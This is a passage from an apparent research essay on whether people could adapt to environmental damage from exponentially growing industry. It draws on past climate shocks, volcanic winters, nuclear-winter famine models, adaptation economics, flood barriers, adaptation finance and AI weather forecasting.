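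| Solar panels fill all unused land and reach the farms | Solar | 7 years | 15 years | 168 years |
| Waste heat warms the planet by 6 °C | Mainly fusion | 10–12 years | 18–22 years | 180–190 years |
| Oxygen falls by 40% | Fossil fuels, if they never ran out | 13 years | 24 years | 193 years |
| Oceans boil | Fusion or sunlight from space | 22 years | 42 years | 400 years |

If growth is slow, carbon is clearly the first danger, and waste heat and a shortage of land wouldn't matter for decades. If industry doubles every year, loss of cropland could come slightly before the danger from carbon, and all the changes except the last three would happen within about two years of each other.

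Because growth is exponential, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of two moves its date by only one doubling time. A more serious uncertainty is whether growth would continue long enough. Taking all the cropland requires five doublings and boiling the oceans requires 22, so growth that stopped after ten would take all the cropland but not boil the oceans.

Switching to another energy source also helps much less when growth is fast. Suppose governments ban fossil fuels once emissions have matched the total since 1850, and industry keeps growing on solar power. Industry that doubles every 23 years would take more than 130 years after the ban to fill the unused land, while industry that doubles every year would fill it and reach farmland in less than two years.

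## What sudden environmental changes have done to people, in history and in models

No society has lived through industrial growth that doubles every year, so evidence about how people would cope has to come from other sudden changes. The closest comparisons are abrupt climate shifts around the end of the last ice age, cold years after large volcanic eruptions, and two events that researchers have only modelled: nuclear winter and a sudden stop to solar geoengineering.

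### Hunter-gatherers in an unstable climate

The Younger Dryas, from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago, was a return to near-glacial cold in the Northern Hemisphere. Estimates of how long Greenland took to cool range from decades to about two centuries. The warming at the end was faster. Ice cores suggest that Greenland warmed by about 10 °C in roughly 60 years, about six times as fast as the whole planet is warming now, and that winds over the North Atlantic shifted in as little as one to three years. But the global average temperature probably changed by less than 1 °C, and much of the Southern Hemisphere warmed while the north cooled.

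People survived both shifts, though not everywhere. In the Levant, some of the world's first villagers seem to have returned to a more mobile life. In North America, the distinctive Clovis spear points disappeared at about the time the cold began, but archaeologists disagree about whether the population fell or people just started making other points. The world had perhaps a few million people, with no fields and few buildings to leave behind, so many could respond to a worse climate by moving elsewhere.

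During the coldest part of the ice age, people abandoned Britain, Ireland and the surrounding region altogether. According to *Summer warmth between 15,500 and 15,000 years ago enabled human repopulation*, they returned once summers there had warmed, which happened up to 500 years before Greenland warmed. The warmth also changed the range of the reindeer that people depended on for food.

The best-dated example of people staying put is Star Carr, a lakeside settlement in Yorkshire from just after the Younger Dryas. In *The resilience of postglacial hunter-gatherers to abrupt climate change*, Blockley, Candy and colleagues (2018) compared 200 radiocarbon dates from the site and the lake edge with a temperature record from the neighbouring lake bed. They reconstructed the temperatures from oxygen isotopes and the remains of midge larvae, and found two cold spells, each about a century long.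 The first cooled the yearly average by about 10 °C and may have delayed settlement, since there are few signs of people at the site until later.

The second event, about 11,100 years ago, lowered the average yearly temperature by about 4 °C. Throughout it, people kept working wood, butchering deer and leaving antler headdresses at the water's edge. They largely abandoned the site only much later, when the reed swamp turned into boggy woodland.

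This is good evidence that a small community could live through a century of cold. But summers cooled by only about 1.5 °C, so most of the change came in winter, and Blockley and colleagues think the red deer were probably unaffected. They also warn that other sites may not show the same pattern, and they estimate only a 65% probability that people arrived before the second cold spell began.

Crombé (2019), in *Mesolithic projectile variability along the southern North Sea basin (NW Europe)*, used 122 radiocarbon dates to show that hunters there changed the design of their stone projectile points around the time of three later cold spells. Crombé's explanation is that food became scarcer and groups used distinctive points to mark their territory. The timing fits this explanation but is only indirect evidence for it.

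### Does surviving one shock help with the next?

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, looked for a general pattern across 30,000 years in 16 regions from the Arctic to the tropics. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population, since more people leave more charcoal and bones behind. They found 154 downturns, which they defined as times when this number fell significantly below the region's growth trend.

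They measured how well a population withstood each downturn with the formula:

resistance = 1 − 2(*b* − *x*) / (*b* + (*b* − *x*))

Here *b* is the level of activity at the start and *x* is the lowest level it reached. A score of 1 means that activity didn't fall, and 0 means that it stopped completely. A second score, resilience, measures how much of the loss people had recovered by the end of the downturn. Downturns with environmental causes, mostly droughts, typically scored 0.65 on the first measure and 0.57 on resilience, which means that activity fell by about a fifth and people regained nearly three-quarters of that loss by the end.

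Populations that had downturns more often scored higher on both resistance and resilience. Frequency accounted for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups, which suggests that farming made people more vulnerable but also gave them more practice. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learned more about their land and built stronger ties with their neighbours.

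The measure of frequency weakens this result. It is the number of downturns a region has had so far, divided by the length of the current one. A region's fourth downturn scores 80 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 8 if it lasts 500. Shorter downturns therefore count as more frequent by definition. They also have less time to become deep, so some of the link may have nothing to do with learning.

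Even if the link is real, it probably wouldn't help people much with fast industrial change. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and the analysis left out any that lasted ten years or less. People also need several similar shocks to learn from, whereas an industry that took over most farmland in five years would be only one shock. People can also learn the wrong lessons from practice. The Norse in Greenland protected themselves against crop failure by relying on a narrow range of seafood, which left them more exposed when the North Atlantic cooled for longer.

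### Volcanic winters

Large volcanic eruptions are the best historical examples of environmental change within months. They put sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms a haze that reflects sunlight for a year or two.

In 536, haze from a large volcanic eruption dimmed the sun over the Mediterranean for more than a year. A second large eruption followed in 540. European summers cooled by roughly 2 °C after each eruption, and chronicles from Ireland to China describe failed harvests. In parts of Scandinavia, people abandoned most of their settlements, and some archaeologists think the population fell by as much as half. The number of people the cold killed across Europe is hard to estimate because plague reached the Mediterranean in 541.

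The record is much better for Tambora, an Indonesian volcano that erupted in April 1815. The eruption killed about 10,000 people directly, and hunger and disease killed tens of thousands more on nearby islands. The planet cooled by only about half a degree, but parts of western Europe were 2 to 3 °C colder than usual in the summer of 1816. Grain prices more than doubled in some places, hungry crowds rioted, and typhus spread through Ireland. Russia had better harvests, and merchants shipped Russian grain west.

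Frost struck New England in every summer month. Farmers sold livestock they could no longer feed and ate fish they had thought unfit for eating. Thousands left Vermont and Maine for the Midwest. Like the families who fled the Dust Bowl in the 1930s, they had somewhere to go. The weather then improved, and most people who had stayed could go on farming as before.

The 1783 Laki eruption in Iceland more closely resembles industrial pollution. It released fluorine, which poisoned the grass and helped kill most of the island's sheep. About a fifth of the population died, mainly from hunger, because they had little other food and few ways to leave.

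### Did Toba nearly end humanity?

The eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago was probably the largest that humans have lived through. It threw out around a thousand times as much material as Mount Pinatubo in 1991. In the 1990s, some researchers proposed that it caused a volcanic winter so severe that only a few thousand people survived. That would help explain why people today are genetically so similar.

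Lake Chala, near Mount Kilimanjaro, provides strong evidence against this. Its mud forms a dark layer in each wet season and a light one in each dry season. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) found Toba's ash in a band about 0.3 millimetres thick and examined the layers around it. The layers show an unusually strong dry season and weak rains after the eruption, then a return to normal within about 18 months. Cooling of more than about 2 °C would have mixed the whole lake and disturbed the layers on the bottom. Park and colleagues estimate that the eruption cooled the region by at most about 0.5 °C, and conclude that people in Africa probably suffered very little.

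People also lived through the eruption much closer to the volcano, in northern India. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found that people occupied the region before and after the eruption.

The near-extinction idea still has some support. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba’s last volcanic activity* calls a volcanic winter likely and says it may have caused a genetic bottleneck. But the paper's own evidence concerns the timing of the eruptions. A seabed core from near the volcano suggests that the main phase consisted of about six eruptions over roughly 10,000 years. If the sulphur came out in several batches, each would have cooled the planet less than a single release, so this evidence seems to make a severe winter less likely. Estimates of the total sulphur have ranged from 100 to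 9,000 million tonnes, and recent ice-core estimates are near the bottom, at about 200 million.

Toba may not have caused a severe volcanic winter, so it is poor evidence that sudden change nearly wiped people out or that humanity can survive such a winter.

The effects of another eruption, near Naples about 40,000 years ago, depended heavily on distance. *The Campanian Ignimbrite Eruption* describes a long gap in settlement near the volcano in southern Italy, while people at several Balkan sites seem to have carried on as before.

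### Nuclear winter

The most detailed models of sudden worldwide famine concern nuclear war. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes the best-known study, led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University. Xia's team ran climate, crop and fishery models with different amounts of soot and calculated how many people each country could feed.

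| Soot | War | Deaths from the bombs | Fall in crop calories | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 27 million | 7% | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States, Russia and others, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | About 90% | 5.3 billion |

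In the worst case, about 80% of the 6.7 billion people in the model run out of food, and hunger kills about 15 times as many people as the bombs do. The cold lasts for about a decade but is worst in the first few years. Australia can still feed itself because its wheat tolerates the cooler weather well, and New Zealand also does better than most countries.

The estimates assume that countries stop trading food, that people have already eaten their stored food, and that half of the crops now fed to animals go to people instead. The results depend heavily on these assumptions. In the 47-million-tonne case, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world. Most of those 2.5 billion people would die because existing food didn't reach them, which is a soft limit to adaptation.

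In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modelled the 150-million-tonne case and found that trade and emergency foods together could potentially feed everyone. This would take far more cooperation than countries usually manage in a crisis.

*That one apocalyptic nuclear famine paper is bunk* argues that Xia's team underestimates farmers, who would switch to hardier crops and clear new land in the tropics. They surely would, and it could save many people in the milder cases. But the people counted in the table run out of food within two years, which leaves time for only a few plantings. In the worst case, even doubling the remaining harvest would restore it to only a fifth of normal.

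A more serious dispute concerns the soot. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a team led by Jon Reisner expects fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely. Bean (2022), in *Nuclear Winter*, argues that an earlier estimate of 180 million tonnes is about 191 times too high. That would leave less than a million tonnes, enough to cool the planet by only about 0.2 °C. The 191 is the product of six corrections, so small errors in each can compound into a large one. If each correction were a factor of only 1.5, about 16 million tonnes would remain, and Xia's team estimates that this much would leave 926 million people without food.

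In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The review contains no new modelling and gives no death toll. It notes that every step from the bombs to the fires, the soot, the climate and the harvest adds uncertainty. The largest war it proposes for future studies involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia's worst case. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided after the review came out.

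The National Academies are clearer about speed. They say gradual warming allows time to adapt, while sudden cooling would leave living things and societies little chance to do so. They mention this mainly to explain why scientists can't predict the effects of fast cooling by reversing the results of studies of slow warming. This is a sensible expert judgement, but they don't present evidence of how quickly people could adapt.

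### A sudden stop to solar geoengineering

In Kemp's scenario, a nuclear war suddenly stops solar geoengineering, the spraying of reflective particles to limit warming. The particles would fall out of the air within a year or two, and much of the warming they had offset would arrive over the following decade or so.

In 2018 the ecologist Christopher Trisos and colleagues modelled spraying five million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere every year for 50 years and then stopping. They calculated how fast plants and animals would have to move to stay in the same temperature. After the spraying stopped, the typical speed was more than 10 kilometres a year, over twice as fast as under ordinary climate change in the places with the most species. Forests can't move that fast, although people easily can. Farmers could plant different crops, but might have to change them again a few years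 later.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in the same year that such a stop is much less likely than people assume. Temperatures would take months to rise noticeably, leaving time to restart the spraying. If a few powerful countries ran the programme and kept spare equipment, only an extreme catastrophe could end it for long. A country that wanted to stop could also reduce the spraying gradually over decades.

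Their argument is convincing for accidents and political quarrels, but weaker for a nuclear war or a collapse of the world economy, either of which would also leave people less able to cope with the heat.

### Shocks that end and growth that continues

In nearly all of these cases, hunger and the diseases that spread among hungry people kill far more people than the event itself. Some places always escape the worst effects, and people there survive. Recovery then depends on conditions improving, or at least stabilizing.

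| Change | How quickly it arrives | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| End of the Younger Dryas | Decades | Permanent, but then fairly stable |
| Tambora | Months | One to three years |
| Nuclear winter, in models | Weeks to months | About ten years |
| End of solar geoengineering, in models | Years | Permanent, but levels off |
| Industry that doubles every year | Years | Gets worse until something stops the growth |

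Sulphur and soot eventually fall out of the air on their own, but factories that build more factories will keep doing so until someone stops them or they run short of something they need.

How much stored food can help depends on whether harvests recover. If harvests fell by half for three years and then recovered, a stockpile that could feed the world for a year and a half would cover the whole shortfall. If solar panels instead spread over cropland, doubling in area every year, and covered all of it in five years, the harvests lost by then would add up to about 1.4 years of food. The same stockpile would run out about five weeks after the last field was covered. To survive, people would need to find a permanent new source of food or get the land back.

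### What the record leaves out

The historical record overstates how well people cope, because survivors and their descendants wrote it. Chroniclers could describe the hunger of 536 and 1816 because enough of society remained to keep records. Small groups that died out may have left nothing that archaeologists would recognise. Humanity's survival of every past disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to study a disaster that had killed everyone.

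No disaster in human history has made the whole planet uninhabitable. People could always get food or land somewhere else, such as grain from Russia or farmland in the Midwest. These cases are therefore useful evidence about changes that leave some regions livable, such as several degrees of warming, but they provide very little evidence about a toxic gas that spread through the entire atmosphere.

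Most of the well-documented fast changes cooled the climate. People can survive cold with clothes, fires and shelter, which is one reason hunger killed so many more people than the cold itself. Humid heat above the body's limit can kill within hours, even when there is plenty of food. If the world warmed quickly, more people might die from the heat itself, and they might die sooner.

Hunter-gatherers could follow the deer, and many farmers in 1816 grew much of what they ate, but most people today buy their food, often from other countries. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a sudden loss of sunlight would cut food imports by 50 to 100% in many countries. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) describes how the United States' large food reserves would give it time to develop other foods, but many poorer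 countries hold much less.

In other ways, people are far better prepared than in 1816. They have weather satellites, refrigeration and ships that can carry grain across an ocean in weeks, and they feed animals a great deal of grain that people could eat instead. A Tambora-sized eruption would probably kill a much smaller share of people today as long as trade continued, but if trade broke down, cities that depend on daily deliveries could run short of food within weeks.

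## Does having more time lead people to adapt?

Sudden shocks have killed many people who had no time to prepare, but having time doesn't guarantee that people will prepare. American farmers, the British government and the countries that pay for climate adaptation have all had decades to respond to a changing or dangerous environment, and some used that time much better than others.

### The cost of a new climate and the cost of getting there

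A warmer country might pay more for cooling every year. It might also have to replace dams in valleys that no longer get enough rain, which is a cost of adjusting to the change. Quiggin and Horowitz (2003), in *Costs of adjustment to climate change*, argue that most of the harm from climate change comes from adjustment costs. Warming helps cold farmland and hurts hot farmland, so the long-run gains and losses largely cancel, but moving farms, dams and grain stores always costs something.

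Australian grain stores, which serve farms within about 25 kilometres, are one example. If the world warmed by 2.5 °C in 50 years, the land that suits grain would shift away from the equator by roughly 10 kilometres a year. A store at the edge of the grain zone would be in the wrong place within three years, although such stores last for decades. The world might grow as much grain as before, but the long-run capital cost of storing it would rise by about half.

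In their model, owners lose nothing extra if they can let old equipment wear out and put its replacement somewhere better. Losses begin when the climate changes faster than equipment wears out, and from then on they rise more than in proportion to the speed. A simple formula captures most of this:

yearly cost = *a* × *W* + *b* × *r*²

Here *W* is the warming so far in degrees, and *r* is the rate of warming in degrees per year. The first term is the cost of living in the new climate, and the second is the cost of adjusting to it. Squaring *r* is a simple way to make fast change disproportionately expensive. Suppose each degree of warming costs 1% of income a year, and adjusting costs 0.1% of income a year when the planet warms by 3 °C in a century.

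| | 3 °C over 100 years | 3 °C over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of warming | 0.03 °C a year | 0.6 °C a year |
| Cost of adjusting, per year of warming | 0.1% of income | 40% of income |
| Total cost of adjusting | 0.1 years' income | 2 years' income |
| Cost of the warmer climate over the first 100 years | 1.5 years' income | 2.9 years' income |
| Loss in the final year of warming | About 3% of income | About 43% of income |

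If warming is 20 times as fast, adjusting to it costs 400 times as much per year but takes a twentieth as long, so the total is 20 times as high. The costs of the hotter climate also begin sooner. The yearly loss matters more than the total, because a family that could live with losing 3% of its income might starve if it lost 43%.

These results depend on the assumption that the cost of adjusting rises with the square of the speed of warming. If the cost rose only in proportion to speed, people would pay the same total whether the warming took five years or a hundred. Quiggin and Horowitz prove that the cost rises more than proportionally when equipment can't be moved, but nobody has measured how much more at 0.6 °C a year.

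They conclude that analysts should concentrate on the rate of change rather than the final temperature. This is reasonable for a few degrees of warming, when better harvests in Canada might offset worse ones in India. It is much less reasonable for changes that make most of the Earth uninhabitable, because the first term is then enormous however slowly the change arrives, and more time reduces only the second term.

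### Learning that the climate has changed

People may also fail to adjust because they don't know that anything has changed. Kelly, Kolstad and Mitchell (2005), in *Adjustment costs from environmental change*, model a firm that doesn't know its weather has become permanently worse and gradually learns this from its own results. They call the firm's lasting loss the "equilibrium response" and its temporary loss while learning the "adjustment cost". According to Moore, who extended the model, the paper's example from American farming implies that learning from weather alone takes decades.

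Fast change is easier to notice, though not by as much as one might hope. Suppose that summer temperatures vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that a farmer keeps records. To tell a steady trend of *r* degrees a year from chance with roughly 95% confidence, the farmer needs about *n* years:

*n* ≈ (6.9 / *r*)^(2/3)

If the local climate warms by 3 °C over a century, a farmer takes about 38 years to detect the change, which leaves 62 years to respond. If it warms by 3 °C in five years, the farmer takes about five years to detect the change, and by then the warming is over. The second warming is 20 times as fast, but detecting it still takes about a seventh as long.

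Forecasts can greatly shorten this period if people believe them enough to spend money. Quiggin and Horowitz point out that guessing wrong is costly either way. After several dry years, a farmer will regret selling up if the rain returns, or staying if the drought is permanent.

### What farmers did with 20 years, and with 55

Burke and Emerick (2016), in *Adaptation to Climate Change*, tested whether American farmers adapt to gradual warming. They compared counties in the eastern United States between 1980 and 2000, when some warmed by more than 1 °C and others cooled slightly. The American Economic Association's *Can American agriculture adapt to a hotter climate?* (2016) gives the example of two Iowa counties 80 miles apart, one of which warmed by about half a degree while the other cooled.

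Farmers can't do much about a single hot summer they didn't expect, so Burke and Emerick used year-to-year weather as a baseline. They found that each extra 24 hours above 29 °C cut maize yields by 0.56%. If farmers had adapted over the two decades, this loss should have been much smaller in the counties that had warmed. It was 0.44%, about a fifth smaller, and that difference could easily be chance. For soybeans the loss was about a third smaller, which could also be chance. Farmers didn't protect their revenue by switching to other crops either.

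Burke and Emerick conclude that long-run adaptation offset less than half of the damage from extreme heat, and more likely none of it. At that rate of adaptation, they expect climate change to leave maize yields about 15% lower by mid-century than they would be without it. They can't tell whether farmers were slow to notice the warming or had few good ways to respond. More time would help farmers who were slow to notice, but not those who had already tried every worthwhile response.

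Massetti (2015), in *Did farmers in the Eastern US adapt to climate change?*, criticises an earlier version of the study for measuring each county's climate with two five-year averages, one centred on 1980 and one on 2000. A five-year period can be unusually hot by chance, so farmers might have been right to ignore a difference between the two averages. In that case, we would learn little from their behaviour about how they respond to a lasting change. This objection is strong, especially if learning takes decades.

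Yu, Miao and Khanna (2021) found a more hopeful result about heat in *Maladaptation of U.S. corn and soybeans to a changing climate*, which used a longer record, from 1951 to 2017. Their method, unlike Burke and Emerick's, allowed the effect of heat on yields to change over time. The maize lost to each unit of extreme heat fell by 44% on average across 20-year gaps and by 58% across a 55-year gap. The reduction was only about a third larger over the longer gap, although that gap was nearly three times as long.

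The crops also got worse at using ordinary warmth and rain. Yu and colleagues estimate that greater tolerance of heat and drought added 33% to maize yields over the whole period, measured against yields around 1960, while poorer performance in normal conditions took away 41%. Maize yields still more than tripled because of other improvements in technology. The equivalent loss for soybeans is 87%, although soybean yields doubled. With such large effects in opposite directions, the model probably does not separate the effects of climate from general progress well, so the size of the trade-off is doubtful, even if breeders do face one.

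Studies using other methods find more adaptation. *A Machine Learning Approach to Measuring Climate Adaptation* (Vilgalys, 2023) finds that American maize and soybean growers offset a significant part of the short-run heat damage in the long run. Huang and Sim (2017) estimate that adaptation could offset about two-thirds of the loss in US farm profits by the end of the century. Profits can recover more than yields because farmers can switch from maize to other crops. Even so, estimates of how much damage adaptation offsets range from none to two-thirds in the United States, a rich and closely studied country.

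Andrew Hultgren of the University of Illinois and colleagues published the broadest estimate in 2025. They studied six staple crops in more than 12,000 regions of 55 countries, according to Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt*. If emissions keep rising, they expect climate change to cut global yields by 24% by 2100, even after farmers change varieties, planting dates and fertiliser use. These changes and rising incomes offset about a third of the loss in 2100, so yields would fall by roughly 36% without them. In 2050 they offset only 23% of the loss, so another half-century of learning and income growth raises the share offset by about 11 percentage points.

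The wealthiest regions lose the most in these projections, 41% of their yields by 2100, compared with 28% in the poorest. Farmers in the Midwest have had an excellent climate and little reason to prepare for a bad one, so wealth alone hasn't led them to adapt. Hultgren's team infers adaptation partly from how farmers in hotter places cope with heat today. Those farmers have had generations to choose their crops and build irrigation, so the offset of one-third is too optimistic for warming that arrives in five years.

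### Air conditioners and abandoned farms

Americans have protected themselves from heat much better than they have protected their maize. In a 2016 study of monthly deaths in each state from 1900 to 2004, Alan Barreca and colleagues found that a day with an average temperature above 27 °C caused about 75% fewer extra deaths after 1960 than in the previous six decades. Home air conditioning explained nearly all of the fall, while electricity and better access to doctors explained little.

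This success took a long time to begin, and time alone did little to bring it about. Summer heat was killing people in American cities long before engineers built the first modern air conditioner in 1902, yet nearly 60 years later, in 1960, only about one home in eight had air conditioning. By 1980, more than half did, because air conditioners had become cheap and families had become richer. The danger hadn't suddenly increased, and most people bought them for comfort.

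In the Dust Bowl, the damage came first and people had to adjust afterwards. Drought and wind stripped the topsoil from much of the Great Plains in the 1930s. The economist Richard Hornbeck (2012) compared counties that had been similar before the storms but lost different amounts of soil. By 1940, farmland in the worst-eroded counties had lost about 30% of its value relative to farmland in the least eroded.

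Some of the ruined wheat fields could still have supported hay or cattle. Farmers were slow to make these changes, even into the 1950s, and Hornbeck estimates that they recovered less than a quarter of the initial loss. Many families left, and the population of the eroded counties kept falling relative to their neighbours for two decades. Scarce credit during the Depression may partly explain why the farms changed so little, since a farmer who wanted to replace wheat with cattle had to buy the cattle.

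Leaving probably helped many families more than staying would have, and it works much faster than restoring soil. But migrants depended on people elsewhere to let them in and hire them. In 1936, the Los Angeles police spent about two months turning poor migrants away at California's borders.

### How long flood barriers and new crops take

Deciding what to build can take up much of the time available for adaptation, as it did with flood barriers. On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge in the North Sea killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands and about 300 in England. Both countries decided that they needed better defences, but the Netherlands started building barriers 20 years before England did.

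The Dutch government appointed a commission within three weeks. Engineers had warned since the 1930s that the dykes were too low and already had plans to close off the estuaries. Work on the first barrier of what became the Delta Works, on the Hollandse IJssel river near Rotterdam, began in 1954, and the barrier was in service by 1958. The whole programme took far longer, and the Eastern Scheldt barrier opened only in 1986, partly because protesters persuaded the government to replace a planned solid dam with gates that would preserve the tides.

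In 1954, a British committee urged officials to look into building a barrier across the Thames. Government departments and shipping interests then argued for years about where to put it and how wide a gap ships needed. Parliament passed a law allowing the barrier in 1972, construction started in 1974, and by 1982 it could protect London. Venice took even longer to build its barrier after the flood of 1966. People argued over the design and the lagoon's ecology before construction began, and a corruption scandal broke out during construction.

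| Barrier | Flood to start of construction | Start of construction to first use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollandse IJssel | 1 year | 4 years | 5 years |
| Thames | 21 years | 8 years | 29 years |
| Venice | 37 years | 17 years | 54 years |

In London and Venice, about 70% of the lead time passed before construction began. If Britain had decided as quickly as the Netherlands did, London would have had its barrier around 1962. The Hollandse IJssel barrier is much smaller than those in London and Venice, which explains some of the difference in building time but hardly any of the difference in the time taken to decide. The Dutch had a prepared plan, a government willing to pay, and a disaster that nobody could dismiss.

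New crop varieties are also slow to reach farmers, even though they don't require legislation. Andrew Challinor and colleagues found in 2016 that a new maize variety in Africa can take up to 30 years to go from the first cross to farmers' fields. Breeders have to select the best plants over several generations and test them in different places. Regulators then approve the variety, seed companies multiply the seed, and farmers have to hear about it, trust it and be able to afford it.

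The climate keeps warming while breeders develop a new variety. Maize matures sooner in hotter weather, which leaves it less time to fill its grain. At the present rate, the planet warms by about 0.8 °C in 30 years, so a variety that suited the climate when breeders made the cross may suit it poorly when farmers sow the seed. Challinor's team suggests breeding instead for the temperatures that climate models forecast. That could work for gradual warming, but if the planet warmed by 0.6 °C a year, it would warm by 6 °C even during a ten-year breeding programme, and breeders would need to know when the warming would stop.

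### Decades of warning and a shortage of money

In the 1992 United Nations climate convention, governments agreed to prepare to adapt to climate change. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now publishes a yearly comparison of the money developing countries need to adapt and the money they get. Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* covers the 2026 edition in most detail. In that edition, UNEP estimates that developing countries will need $305 billion a year by 2035, or $420 billion after inflation. Most private companies' own needs could add $260 billion a year.

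Developed countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in public money for climate adaptation in 2024, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026). That was $1 billion more than the year before. If funding kept rising by $1 billion a year, it would take about 275 years to reach $305 billion. Funding was similarly low in 2022, at $28 billion, according to UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025).

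Developing countries also spend about $50 billion a year of their own money on adaptation. At the 2025 climate talks, governments called for rich countries to triple their contribution by 2035. Even if that happened and developing countries' own spending rose to $69 billion, more than half of the estimated need would remain unmet.

The estimate of need is uncertain because it rests partly on plans that countries wrote themselves, and governments hoping for money have a reason to ask for a lot. But even halving the estimate wouldn't close the gap. The world could afford the full $305 billion, which is about a quarter of 1% of its annual output. But low-income countries might have to spend around 4% of their income on adaptation, so many of them face a soft limit that outside money could remove.

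The money that does arrive often comes on poor terms or goes to other purposes. Loans made up 55% of adaptation finance in 2024, and about half of the lending was on commercial or similarly unfavourable terms, which strains countries already in debt. UNEP also examined 111 investments by 13 climate funds and found that only 15 had a strong adaptation rationale. Resilience was a side benefit in another 75, and the remaining 21 had no direct connection with adaptation.

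Countries have spent the past three decades mostly planning how to adapt, so a lack of plans isn't the main problem. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, 172 of 197 countries had a national adaptation plan, strategy or policy by 2025, although 36 of these were out of date. UNEP also blames slow adaptation on unclear responsibilities and poor coordination between departments, which more money alone wouldn't fix.

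### When extra time is enough

People who rely on conventional methods need time to adapt. The Dutch had money, engineers and a plan, and still took five years to build a barrier across one river. If a harm doubles every year and people respond when it is a quarter of the way to a habitability threshold, they have two years before it reaches the threshold. Unless emergency programmes or AI can greatly shorten the work, most people who rely on conventional methods will adapt too late.

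Time alone is much less often enough. In these cases, people used it best when a household could buy its own protection and feel the benefit the same day, as with air conditioning, and worst when one group had to pay to protect another, as with adaptation finance. Indoor farms and shelters for whole cities would probably be more like adaptation finance, since few of the families who needed them could pay for them alone. An extra 20 years would help those families much more if their incomes rose during that time, or if someone had already promised to pay.

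Moving away is often the fastest response, but people need somewhere to go. If solar panels took over most of the world's farmland, people who left one ruined district would often end up in another.

Finally, people have to act before the damage is bad enough to convince them. Slow change gives forecasters time to be proved right and voters time to get used to the expense, but it also makes delay feel safe. Dutch engineers' warnings had little effect until the sea flooded the land. A government that waits for a disaster and then builds as fast as the Dutch did will finish its first defence five years after the disaster, when a harm that doubles every year will be 32 times as large.

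## Could AI-assisted protection be built in time?

Adaptation lead time is the time it takes to detect a danger, agree on a response, design protection, produce it, and deliver it to everyone who needs it. AI has already sped up some detection and design. It has done far less for agreement and delivery, which could easily take longer than the other three steps combined.

### Detection

AI's clearest measured gains are in weather forecasting. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* covers the European weather centre's first year of operational AI forecasts. For most variables, their errors up to 15 days ahead were 5 to 15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based model, giving up to a day more notice of rain. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day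 forecasts, an improvement that would normally take about a decade. In 2025 its AI helped American forecasters predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica.

*Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a Google system that warns of flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead. Google trained it on news reports of past floods, so it also works in countries with few instruments. Twelve hours' notice can cut flash flood damage by 60%, but the warnings are far from reliable. Official American flash flood warnings, measured the same way, caught only 22% of major floods, and Google's system does about as well in many of the countries that flood most often. River floods develop more slowly, and Google Research forecasts them up to seven days ahead.

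AI weather models are trained on past weather, so they might fail once the climate moves beyond anything on record. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that three AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and did worse the further a record was broken. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply that those models gave a single forecast, which tends towards the average of the possible outcomes and so smooths out extremes. They tested four AI systems that give a range of forecasts instead. Over land in 2022, these systems forecast record heat and cold better than the leading physics-based system at almost every lead time from two to ten days. Their advantage for wind shrank for the most extreme records.

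*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about record heat, but doesn't rule out failures further outside the training data. The 2022 records exceeded past temperatures by a small amount compared with 6 °C of warming in a decade, so nobody knows how accurate these forecasts would be under such warming.

All of this adds hours or days of notice, which is enough time to leave a flood plain but not to replace a harvest. People would need years of notice for damage from fast-growing industry. They could detect the threat earlier by counting factories than by measuring temperatures, and AI could help by reading satellite images and trade records. But AI can't remove the natural variation that hides a new trend in the weather.

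Warnings also have to reach people. A United Nations report in November 2026 found that 136 countries now have systems that warn of several kinds of hazard, but about one in three countries has none (allAfrica, *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives*, 2026). Death rates from disasters are 6.1 times lower in countries with good systems, though these countries probably also have better roads and hospitals.

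### Agreement

Major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An AI can draft a planning application in minutes, but neighbours still need time to read it and object.

Governments can choose to shorten permitting times. Automated systems have already been used to issue permits quickly for data centres in Texas. But faster permits would help people building factories as much as people building shelters.

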